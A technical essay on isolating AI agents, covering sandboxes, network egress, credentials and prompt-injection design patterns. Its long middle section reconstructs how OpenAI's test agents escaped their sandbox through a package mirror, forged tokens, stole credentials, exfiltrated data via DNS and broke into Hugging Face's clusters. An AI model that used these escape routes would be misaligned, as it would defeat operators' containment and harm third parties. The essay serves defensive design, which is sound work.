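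### The case for lighter isolation on one person's computer

A coding agent on a developer's laptop doesn't share the machine with other customers. It may run dozens of short commands a minute, and each needs the real project, the installed tools and often the network. Developers turn off sandboxes that slow them down, so the practical alternative to a light sandbox is often no sandbox.

*Sandlock* compiles every rule that can be fixed in advance into Landlock and seccomp, which the kernel enforces directly. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on what the code does as it runs, such as which address it tries to contact. Sandlock needs no administrator rights. It can hold back a command's changes to files until the agent's software accepts or discards them. It can also split a task into stages with different permissions, so that no stage has access to both private data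 and the network.

In the developers' tests, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock and about 44 times as long in a new Docker container. At 30 commands a minute, that adds up to about eight seconds of every minute in Docker and a fifth of a second under Sandlock. Reusing one container for all the agent's commands narrows the gap, but then every command has the same permissions and can interfere with later ones. The Redis database ran at normal speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of it in Docker. Common build tools worked under Sandlock once the policy gave them access to their temporary folders.

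When Sandlock's supervisor must check each network message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That hardly matters for an agent, whose calls to a language model take at least a tenth of a second. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later, so it doesn't help on a Mac or on Windows, and its limits on memory and processes are weaker than a container's against code that tries to exhaust the machine.

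Its developers ran ten checks of the rules, such as trying to read a forbidden file, and all ten passed. The checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they don't measure what a determined attacker could do. The developers write that a microVM "remains the right answer" where hostile customers share a machine.

Commercial coding agents make a similar trade. Anthropic says that Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands cut permission prompts by 84%. By default, the sandbox lets commands read files but not contact the network, so a command that reads an SSH key has no obvious way to send it out. But Anthropic's documentation explains that the agent's built-in file tools and any connected tool servers run outside the sandbox, directly on the computer. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a flaw in which a command inside the sandbox could create a link to a folder outside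 the workspace, and Claude Code's own unconfined process could later follow that link and write there.

All these designs are vulnerable to kernel flaws, which their threat models exclude. That was reasonable for a laptop in 2024, when few people would use a kernel exploit against one developer. Using one takes far less effort when it is published the same day as the flaw and an agent can adapt it to the machine the agent is running on. Lighter isolation is still a sensible default for developers working on their own code, as long as the laptop installs kernel updates promptly. For a stranger's repository, or any task that involves reading many untrusted pages, the developer should use a virtual machine or cloud session that contains only a copy of that project.

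## Limiting what the code can reach over the network

A microVM keeps hostile code off the host, but the code may do harm without reaching it. In the data-analysis company, each run already holds a customer's files and a warehouse token. If the run can also contact the internet, hostile code can send both to an attacker. Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences." Egress is the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. Tuttle was writing for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes.

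### No network, an allowlist or a proxy

Cutting off the network entirely is the simplest choice, because nobody has to judge which destinations are safe or maintain a list of them. The block has to include DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. A lookup usually reaches a server run by the name's owner, so an attacker who owns a name can receive data through lookups and send back instructions in the answers.

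Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a hosted service that runs agents' code, had a sandbox mode with "no network access" that still allowed DNS lookups. *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust showed how an attacker could use these lookups to control code in the sandbox and extract data. BeyondTrust told Amazon in September 2025. Amazon decided the lookups were intended behaviour and pointed customers to a different mode, which runs inside a private network they control. A team should therefore test what a vendor's "no network" setting blocks before relying on it.

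An allowlist permits named destinations and refuses all others. Products differ in how they treat an empty or missing list. In Vercel's product, an empty custom policy blocks everything, including DNS, but a sandbox with no policy has unrestricted internet access (Vercel, *Sandbox firewall*). Tuttle mentions empty allowlists that let everything through as a known way for sandboxes to leak. The list can also change during a run, so a sandbox can start with access to a package registry and lose it before any untrusted code starts.

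A proxy makes requests on the code's behalf and can inspect, record or refuse each one. Cloudflare (2026) added one to its sandboxes in April, with a mode that blocks requests to any host the customer has not approved. A package mirror is a proxy that fetches only software packages.

Like the package mirror, any proxy has the outside connection that the sandbox lacks, and it can fail to apply its own rules. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs, and a proxy on the host adds the developer's credentials to approved requests. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, a modified third-party add-on could make the proxy send those credentials to destinations the developer had never approved, without breaking the microVM's isolation (CVE-2026-136998). Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026.

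### What an allowlist checks

"Approved destination" can mean four things, depending on what the firewall compares with its list.

| Check | What the firewall compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The destination's numeric address | Other sites at the same address |
| Name | The site name the code declares when it opens an encrypted connection | Whether the code really wants that site |
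| Certificate | The server's proof that it controls the name | What the code asks the server to do |
| Request | The decrypted request, including the site, path and type | Data hidden in a request that the rules permit |

Address checks work for any kind of traffic and suit internal services with fixed addresses. They work poorly on the public internet, where one address may serve thousands of unrelated sites. Address rules can also undo stricter name rules. In Vercel's firewall, for example, the two apply independently, so code can contact anything in a permitted address range without a name check. A policy that permits address ranges but no names also leaves DNS lookups unrestricted.

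A name check is easy because the name travels unencrypted at the start of the connection. But the code supplies the name, so it can declare an approved site and then, inside the encrypted connection, request a different one on the same shared hosting. According to Vercel's documentation, many hosting companies reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall does not prevent them by default. Chaser Systems, a security vendor, describes a related gap in which the declared name doesn't prove which address the code is contacting. A firewall can close that gap by looking up the name itself and ignoring the address the code chose.

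Checking a server's certificate exposes an impostor, because an unapproved server normally can't prove that it controls an approved name. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so the firewall has to take part in the connection to read it.

To check encrypted requests, a proxy has to decrypt them. Vercel and Cloudflare both do this by creating a certificate authority for each sandbox and making the sandbox trust it. In Vercel's firewall, a rule for certain paths only selects which requests get special handling. Other requests to the approved site go through unchanged unless the list ends with a rule that rejects them. If the approved site accepts uploads from the public, as code-hosting sites do, a normal-looking request can send stolen data to an attacker's account there. The team can reduce this risk by allowing only downloads.

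### From OpenAI's sandbox into Hugging Face

All four checks concern the connection between the sandbox and its destination. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped through a destination that OpenAI had approved, then crossed several more boundaries.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents write working exploits, on two models with reduced safeguards. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, took most of the actions that followed. Each agent had its own container with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through a shared instance of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted and which had its own internet connection.

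On 26 May, during earlier training runs, agents first used Artifactory as a relay from the sandbox to the internet. They exploited a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a caller make a server send requests to destinations the caller chooses. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run found that Artifactory did not properly verify the signature on a login token, and they became its administrators. Their activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt it, removed the login that agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

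OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt service, using a separate, previously unknown flaw. The repair had lasted less than two days, and no cyber tests were running for much of that time.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes the escape as taking an hour and combining the request forgery with the token flaw. In a timeline published two weeks later, OpenAI reported that agents had been using the service as a relay six weeks before the July escape, and that responders had already blocked the token flaw by then. A team that read only GitLab's version might conclude that fixing two bugs would have been enough.

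On 9 July, agents found a public application that ran code without requiring a login. It belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents took over the customer's container and used it as a base with ordinary internet access. Modal says that neither its platform nor the isolation between its customers was breached.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. The tokens let agents upload files as those users. This required no flaw in Hugging Face's software, and there was barely a boundary between the public site and user accounts, since the site exists to accept uploads from strangers.

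Hugging Face's production servers open uploaded datasets so that visitors can view the contents. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a crafted dataset exploited a file disclosure flaw to make one of these servers return its own private files, including credentials. At 16:07 the same day, agents ran a command on a server using a template injection, in which a program treats text from a file as code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first described both flaws as ways to run code. The company's later timeline, which the security company Elastic summarises, corrected the account of the first flaw.

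The data-analysis company's preview service, which parses reports that a stranger's code may have written, is in the same position.

Agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one production machine. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from the first command on one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They used stolen credentials for much of this.

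Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays the attack through 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The replay begins before the first intrusion into the company's own servers because it includes the agents' activity on the borrowed machine. The agents did less damage than their access allowed. Hugging Face verified that its published packages and container images were clean, and found no tampering with public models or datasets. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with cyber benchmarks.

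Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part, mostly to learn how the test was scored. An intruder who wanted to steal or destroy data would have had the same access.

Data left Hugging Face by permitted routes as well. Agents placed some private files in public repositories on Hugging Face, and an allowlist for its dataset servers would very probably have included that site. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent reconstruction from public evidence, also reports that agents sent data out in DNS requests.

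### Modelling each permitted service as hostile

The rule against direct internet access covered only the sandbox's own connections, not the mirror's, so no agent had to defeat it to reach the internet. The sandbox's transitive reach, which includes the mirror's connections, was the whole internet from the day OpenAI gave it access to Artifactory.

A threat model should assume that the attacker already controls each permitted service. The team's map lists what each service can contact, and the team adds what an attacker could read and change from there. This is easier to work out than whether the service has a flaw, which nobody can know in advance. If that access would be unacceptable for some service, the team has to cut the service's connections or take it off the allowlist.

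A longer allowlist also increases the risk. Suppose each permitted service independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker's model can find. The chance that at least one is vulnerable is 19% with two services and 65% with ten. Shortening the list helps, but even one service leaves a 10% chance, so the team also has to limit what an attacker can reach through it.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considers the escape a classic failure of segregation. The agents were isolated from one another, but all of them could reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI puts more weight on the previously unknown flaws and on how well the agents worked together. The escape required both the weak segregation and the flaws, but OpenAI could control only the segregation. New flaws in Artifactory were bound to turn up. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy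 of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that JFrog's release notes eventually credited OpenAI staff with eight numbered vulnerabilities. If Artifactory could have contacted only a few package collections, the same request forgery would have reached only those.

Information can leave a sandbox through a permitted service that belongs to someone other than the sandbox's owner. On 12 October 2026 the security startup AIR published a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that code in the sandbox could send a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. Checking the certificate could then cause that server to contact an attacker's server and pass information to it. The filter detected nothing unusual because the sandbox never connected to a forbidden address.

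AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. Its co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time to find a fix and did not yet know how it would work. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley, so this account comes from AIR. A fix is plausibly difficult because the request that leaks the data comes from a server that Vercel does not run.

ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a two-week, $1 million bounty programme in August in which Vercel expressly invited researchers to defeat its sandbox's firewall. AIR thinks the flaw is old, so it probably existed during the programme. If it did, either nobody reported it or a report did not lead to a fix.

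A proxy that decrypts traffic should help here, because it opens its own connection to the approved server and doesn't pass on the code's certificate. This works only if the proxy doesn't contact outside addresses when it handles the certificate. Approving only servers with restricted outgoing connections is safer, which is possible for internal services but rarely for public ones.

### GitLab's advice and OpenAI's changes

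For package services, GitLab recommends blocking the routes that a program installing packages never uses, such as those for administration, configuration and renewing tokens. It also recommends limiting the service's own connections to the collections it serves, and monitoring the service, since its normal traffic varies little. Finally, it advises treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the public internet.

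OpenAI partly applied the route-blocking advice in its repair of 5 and 6 July. It blocked paths that agents had abused, but Artifactory kept its route to the internet, and agents escaped again by 8 July. GitLab's version of the advice is stricter because it would block every route that an installer doesn't need, even those nobody has abused. That might have stopped the July escape, but only if the new flaw lay outside the download routes. Limiting the service's own connections doesn't depend on where the flaw is, so it is the most valuable of the four measures.

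OpenAI went further after the break-in. On 20 July it initially denied all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes involved. In August it described a permanent design with these rules:

- Research workloads may contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. The limits also cover indirect paths through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.
- High-risk code gets neither direct nor transitive internet access, except to a cached internet service that certain workflows need.
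- Two independent layers restrict the network, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster around it.
- Workloads and compromised services cannot alter their own network boundaries.

The last rule addresses an incident on 19 July, when agents used stolen cloud credentials to create public load balancers, which pass internet traffic on to internal machines. This potentially exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A firewall is of little use if the code behind it can obtain credentials to create a route around it.

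If an attacker could get past each of two independent layers of defence 10% of the time, they would get past both only 1% of the time. But if one administrator account controls both layers, an attacker who steals it gets past both at once, and the second layer adds no protection against that theft. The layers need separate software and separate administrators.

The exception for a cached internet service is also a risk. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used OpenAI's earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. A cache that passes on new requests is a proxy with internet access. For high-risk code, the cache should return only pages it has already stored.

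The evidence that the new design works is so far OpenAI's own description of it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned changes.

### Redrawing the package mirror

The data-analysis company's mirror has the same basic structure as OpenAI's. Agents exploited four classes of flaw in Artifactory, and a new design has to remove them.

| Class of flaw | First use | What would remove the route |
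|---|---|---|
| Request forgery | 26 May, then through another flaw on 8 July | A mirror with no onward internet connection |
| Unverified token signature (CVE-2026-65616) | 26 June | A mirror with no accounts or tokens |
| Content stored under a trusted name (CVE-2026-66384) | 9 July | A mirror that never fetches on request |
| Unsafe unpacking of package data | 13 July | A mirror that never opens packages |

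The 9 July flaw is the most dangerous to other customers. It let agents store their own container image in Artifactory under the name of a trusted one, so a later user could have received the wrong image. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone did.

The company can replace the mirror with a plain file server. It holds a list of packages that staff have approved, with a fingerprint for each. The fingerprint is a short value calculated from the file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. Runs can do nothing on the server except download files. The server has no login, no administration page on the network the runs use, and no connection to the internet.

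A separate machine, the importer, downloads new package releases from public collections, scans them and copies them to the file server's storage. Runs cannot send the importer anything. An attacker who took over the file server still couldn't reach the internet from it, but might tamper with the files. The file server should therefore have only read access to its storage, and each sandbox should refuse any package whose fingerprint doesn't match the list the sandbox receives from the orchestrator.

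The orchestrator can prevent hostile code from contacting even this server. The model's program names the packages it uses, so the orchestrator can install them in a fresh microVM, close the connection to the file server, copy in the customer's files and only then start the program. The order matters because the model may have read hidden instructions in those files. At the installation stage, those instructions can only affect which approved packages are installed. If the stored image already contains common packages, most runs skip the download.

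That leaves the warehouse as the only service the running code can contact. The host's firewall permits only the warehouse's address, and the image stores that address in a file so that runs don't need DNS. The team then models the warehouse as hostile too. Many database products can load files from web addresses or call outside services, and any such feature would again give code in the sandbox a route to the internet, this time through the warehouse. The company should turn those features off and also block the warehouse's outgoing connections, in case a flaw turns one back on.

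A second set of rules in the company's cloud network enforces the same limits. A different administrator account controls it, and neither the orchestrator nor any run holds a credential for that account. The team should test each set by turning off the other and confirming from inside a sandbox that forbidden connections still fail.

| Connection | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Run to mirror | Any request, at any time | Downloads only, before the customer's files arrive |
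| Mirror to internet | Whenever a run asks for a package | None |
| Run to warehouse | Open | One fixed address |
| Warehouse to internet | Nobody had checked | None |
| Run to DNS | Open | None |

### What customers lose

Some analyses will fail because they need a package that isn't on the approved list. Suppose the list covers 98% of runs, leaving 400 runs a day that it doesn't. If the model can rewrite three-quarters of those programs to use an approved package, 100 runs a day still fail, and an average customer sees a failure about once every 20 days. The error message should name the missing package and offer a way to request it, or customers will assume the agent is broken.

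Somebody then has to review the package requests. Ten requests a week, at an hour each, take more than a full working day. Attackers can ask for packages too, so a request from a customer shouldn't count as evidence that a package is safe.

The company may also hold back new releases for a week, because the public often discovers a compromised release within days. This also delays security fixes, but the delay matters less for packages that exist only inside a run. The run may be executing hostile code anyway, and a flaw in one of its libraries adds little to what that code can already do. Libraries that parse customers' files are an exception, because a flaw there would let a hostile file take control without first getting the model to run hostile code. Security fixes to those libraries should skip the wait once someone has checked them.

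The larger loss is live information. On its own, a sandbox with no internet access can't compare a customer's sales with today's exchange rates or with prices on a competitor's website. The importer can collect a few popular public sources each day and supply them as files, which covers exchange rates and holidays but not the competitor's prices. For requests like that, the company can use two sandboxes in turn. The first has internet access but no customer data, and it saves what it finds to a file. The second has that file and the customer's data, but no internet access. The file may contain hidden instructions, so the second sandbox must be as restricted as any other.

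The two stages take longer and fail for some jobs, such as looking up each of a customer's own clients online, where the search terms are private. The company has to refuse those jobs or ask the customer to accept the exposure for that one task. If the customer accepts, the approval should cover only named sites and expire when the run ends.

The same restrictions disrupt coding agents more. Developers add packages, clone repositories and read documentation all day, and a short list of approved destinations would block much of that work. A team may instead allow access to a file server that carries most public packages after a waiting period, and read-only access to a few documentation sites. This still blocks uploads, which an attacker who wants the source code needs most. But a developer's agent usually has to upload its finished work to the company's code host, and a firewall cannot determine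 from the destination alone whether the receiving repository belongs to the company or the attacker. Only a proxy that reads the request can distinguish them.

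## Limiting credentials and permissions

With the network closed off, code in the data-analysis company's sandbox can contact only the warehouse, and its token determines what it can do there. Least privilege means giving each piece of code only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it.

An attacker who can write any exploit may take over everything inside the sandbox, including the guest kernel and any secret in memory. But the attacker can't change what the token gives access to, because the warehouse sets that access on another machine. The attacker therefore gains only what the sandbox holds and what its identity is allowed to do elsewhere.

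To get more access, the attacker needs a flaw in the service that checks permissions, or a mistake by whoever set them. One such flaw let OpenAI's agents become administrators of the package mirror.

### What one warehouse token exposes

Suppose each of the 2,000 customers keeps 40 tables in the warehouse. By the earlier estimate, the agent follows hidden instructions about once every five days, or 73 times a year.

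| Token | Exposed by one hijacked run | Exposed by 73 hijacked runs |
|---|---|---|
| One token shared by all runs | All 80,000 tables of 2,000 customers | The same, from the first hijacking onwards |
| One token per run, for one customer | 40 tables of one customer | At most 73 customers |
| One token per run, for two tables | Two tables of one customer | At most 146 tables |

Regardless of how good the exploits are, a shared token exposes every customer's data within about a week, while a separate token for each run limits each customer's chance of exposure to less than 4% a year if attacks are spread evenly across customers.

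Limiting the token makes a larger difference against a hostile customer, who doesn't need hidden instructions to work. With the shared token, any of the 2,000 customers could write code that copies all the other customers' tables. A token limited to the customer's own data would expose nothing they couldn't already read.

The token should also be read-only. If a hijacked run could write to the warehouse, it could plant hidden instructions in tables that later runs read, and hijack those runs too.

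### A new identity for each run

OpenAI used to give many research workloads the same login to its package mirror, and it reports that agents needed only this login to build their message board there, without exploiting a flaw. If each run has its own identity, a service can prevent one run from accessing another's files, and its logs record which run made each request. The company can also cancel one run's access without stopping the rest.

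The data-analysis company's web application identifies the customer at login and passes the account number to a small issuing service, which creates a warehouse token for that customer and that run. The model must never supply the account number, because a model that has read a hostile file might supply another customer's.

The issuing service can create a token for any customer, which makes it the most valuable target. In July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, agents found the key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens among a cluster's stored secrets. They could then make valid tokens instead of stealing them. On 19 July, other agents recovered signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of OpenAI's mirror, and made themselves administrators again.

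The company can keep its signing key in a key-management service, which signs tokens on request and never releases the key. An attacker who took over the issuing service could then request tokens only until the company regained control of it.

A token that expires after ten minutes lasts long enough for a two-minute run. The short lifetime mainly protects against later use, for example if the token ends up in a log. It does little during the run, since the attacker in the marimo case copied a database's tables within 30 seconds of listing them. Expiry also doesn't help if the attacker can renew the token, so the sandbox must have no access to the issuing service.

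If a token is limited to two tables, those tables must be chosen before the uploaded file can influence the choice. The model can choose them in a first step, where it sees only the customer's question and the names of their tables. The issuing service then creates the token, and the model reads the file only after that. Some analyses will need another table and will have to start again. Allowing five tables would avoid many of these failures and still block access to the other 35.

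The hijacked run can still do anything the token permits. It can read every row of both tables, even if the question was about one region, and hide the data in its report. If the sales manager forwards that report to the supplier who planted the instructions, the data leaves by a route that no firewall covers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which specific actions are authorised.

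The company can reduce this exposure by limiting the token to a view, a saved query that leaves out columns such as names and bank details. It can also cap the number of rows and the computing time, because a hostile program could otherwise run up a large warehouse bill using only queries the token permits.

### Keeping the secret out of the sandbox

A credential broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret. Code in the sandbox sends its query without a token. The broker works out which run is calling, checks the query against that run's permissions, adds the token and passes the query to the warehouse. Code that takes over the sandbox therefore finds no token to steal. Brokers are also useful for older services that offer only a single password with full access, because the broker can impose narrower limits, though it is then the only thing enforcing them.

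A broker stops the code from stealing the token but not from misusing it, because the code can still ask the broker for anything its run is allowed to do. The broker also holds many customers' secrets, so a flaw in it can expose them. The flaw in Docker's proxy, for example, could send a developer's credentials to unapproved destinations.

A service can also leak the secret. OpenAI lists "bearer reflection" among its agents' ways of capturing credentials, which apparently means getting a server to repeat a credential it has received. The broker should therefore add each secret only to requests for the service that issued it, and remove the secret from any reply.

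Since the broker no longer receives a token from the code, it needs another way to identify the run. The host can identify it by the microVM's own virtual network connection, which code inside can't change. But an attacker who escaped to the host could pose as any run on it. If one server handles all the work, it has about 83 runs at a time, and nearly every customer's runs would pass through it over a working day. With ten servers, each would have about eight runs at a time, but a customer with ten runs a day would still have a 65% chance of using the compromised server at least once that day. The company should therefore rebuild its hosts often as well as spread the work.

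A program on a cloud machine can also get temporary credentials for the machine's role from the cloud's metadata service, which it reaches at a fixed internal address. At Hugging Face, agents ran a script on each server they took over to collect these credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked containers across the whole cluster from reaching the service only after the incident.

At the data-analysis company, the firewall around each microVM permits only the warehouse's address, so it already blocks the metadata service. The preview service and the package importer need the same block. Blocking the metadata service doesn't protect secrets stored elsewhere on a machine, such as the credentials that Hugging Face's file disclosure flaw exposed. It also doesn't help once an attacker controls the host, so the host's role should permit little more than starting and stopping runs.

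### Two credentials from Hugging Face's servers

The Hugging Face dataset servers that OpenAI's agents took over all did the same job, but credentials taken from two of them led to very different results.

On one server, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for the node, the machine beneath the server's container. Kubernetes accepted them as genuine and let the agent read details of that node and its pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. It denied the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

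On another server, an agent used the server's Kubernetes token to read a secret belonging to a connector for Hugging Face's access-management tool. Around midnight on 11 July, it used the connector's credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. OpenAI describes this as "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access" to the cluster. According to noze, a provisioning error had put the connector's account in system:masters, a Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights, and the credential gave access to several clusters. The security company SecureLayer7 reports that the agent had full control of two clusters within one second.

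Neither agent needed another exploit to use its credential. In the connector's case, three mistakes combined. A server that only had to parse datasets could read the connector's secret, several clusters shared one credential, and the account behind it had unlimited rights. Correcting any of the three would have reduced the damage. The secret was also stored with others, and SecureLayer7 says that reading that one object exposed 136 keys.

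Agents used a Hugging Face network key to add a machine they had taken over at Modal to Hugging Face's private network. This got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's code repositories.

The node credential was also more dangerous than the refusals suggest. noze reports that the intruders used node credentials to request fresh tokens for other identities. OpenAI describes an agent that used such requests, together with access to the node's management program, to enter a privileged workload and gain root on the machine. A credential limited to one machine can still be dangerous if a privileged workload shares that machine, so the data-analysis company should not run privileged workloads on the hosts that run customers' code.

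Permissions were more effective in Hugging Face's cloud account. SecureLayer7 reports that the cloud's permission system blocked every real change the agent attempted, and that the agent issued its destructive commands in dry-run mode, which changes nothing.

### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful actions

Some tasks need a powerful permission that the methods so far can't remove. For example, an agent that emails customers has to be able to send email. The remaining option is to stop untrusted text from influencing how the agent uses the permission.

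Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. This limit applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule allows an agent to swap properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens private data.

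The data-analysis agent reads strangers' files and private tables, so it must not change anything or communicate externally. Its read-only token and closed network meet that condition. If a developer later adds a button that lets the agent email its report, the agent will have all three properties, because it will read untrusted files, have access to private data and be able to communicate externally.

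The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, but it only counts an agent's properties and doesn't measure how much access each one gives. A token for all 2,000 customers and a token for two tables both count as access to private data. An agent without access to private data can also do harm, because an attacker who controls it gains a machine with internet access. OpenAI's agents used the machine at Modal in this way. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

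Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so all six of their patterns give up some generality.

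| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | A hostile request can pick any action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Give a wrong answer about its own document |
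| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text and returns values that the first never sees | Change those values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

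The right-hand column again shows misuse of a permitted action. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An attacker who hides text in the calendar can rewrite the whole message, though they can't add a recipient.

### CaMeL and what it costs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines developer Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern with the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on the data. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text when the program needs it. A special interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from and applies security policies before each tool call.

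If the sales manager asks the agent to summarise a supplier's spreadsheet and email the result to the finance team, hidden instructions in the spreadsheet can't add a second email, because the program was written before the agent read the spreadsheet. If the program took the recipient's address from the spreadsheet, a policy could refuse the call because the address came from an untrusted source. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) presents this approach as a complement to sandboxing, since a sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email containing stolen data. It also criticises the choice of Python for the programs, because the language's flexibility makes it hard to guarantee where information can flow.

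*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop in task performance in systems where one agent delegates work to others. In tests of five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average when every agent used CaMeL, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

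If the data-analysis company lost 13.4 points, about 2,700 more of its 20,000 daily runs would fail, compared with the 100 a day it loses to the package restrictions. Its tasks differ from the tested ones, so the real number could be well above or below that. The tests also ran without security policies, which would refuse some legitimate calls.

To measure the benefit, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers point out that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for it, and they didn't test attackers who adapt. The case for using CaMeL with a strong model therefore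 rests more on how it works than on these scores.

The attacks that still succeeded all relied on one agent treating another agent's message as its user's instructions. In a demonstration, a user asked an orchestrating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A second agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL kept that text away from the planning models of both agents. The orchestrating agent's program then pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and sent the email, even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

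Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Under mild assumptions, in any such system with more than one agent and one untrusted data source, some user request will let untrusted data shape another agent's plan. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model has no access to the data. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL, and it lowered scores by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of an existing plan the program takes.

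The data-analysis company doesn't need CaMeL for the analysis itself, because a hijacked run can only read two tables and write a report. CaMeL would also suit that work badly. Its privileged model has to write a program without seeing the data, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output in advance, and customers' spreadsheets come with no such description. The company can't show the model the column names, because an attacker may have written them.

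The company should apply the idea when it adds a powerful action, such as emailing the finished report. An ordinary program can send the email after the run has ended, using only addresses from the customer's account settings. Hidden instructions could still change the report's contents, but not who receives it.

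## Checking commands before they run and files after

The controls described so far limit what code can do, whether or not it is hostile. Most agent products also inspect what the agent reads, the commands it proposes or the files it leaves behind, and block whatever looks dangerous.

The data-analysis company could add such checks at several points in a run. A prompt-injection classifier, a model trained to recognise hidden instructions, could check the customer's spreadsheet before the agent reads it. After the agent writes its program, a blocklist could reject forbidden names and commands. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, could estimate what the program would do. A second model could compare the program with the customer's question, and a person could make the final decision.

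All of these checks are friction controls, because an attacker can rewrite an attack until it passes. The usual tests overstate how much friction the checks add.

### Why scores against fixed attacks mislead

Most developers test a defence on a published set of attacks and report the share that succeeded. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) fitted an attack to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. They used four methods: a search guided by the target model's internal calculations, an attacking model that learned from its successes, a language model that repeatedly varied the most promising attacks, and an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

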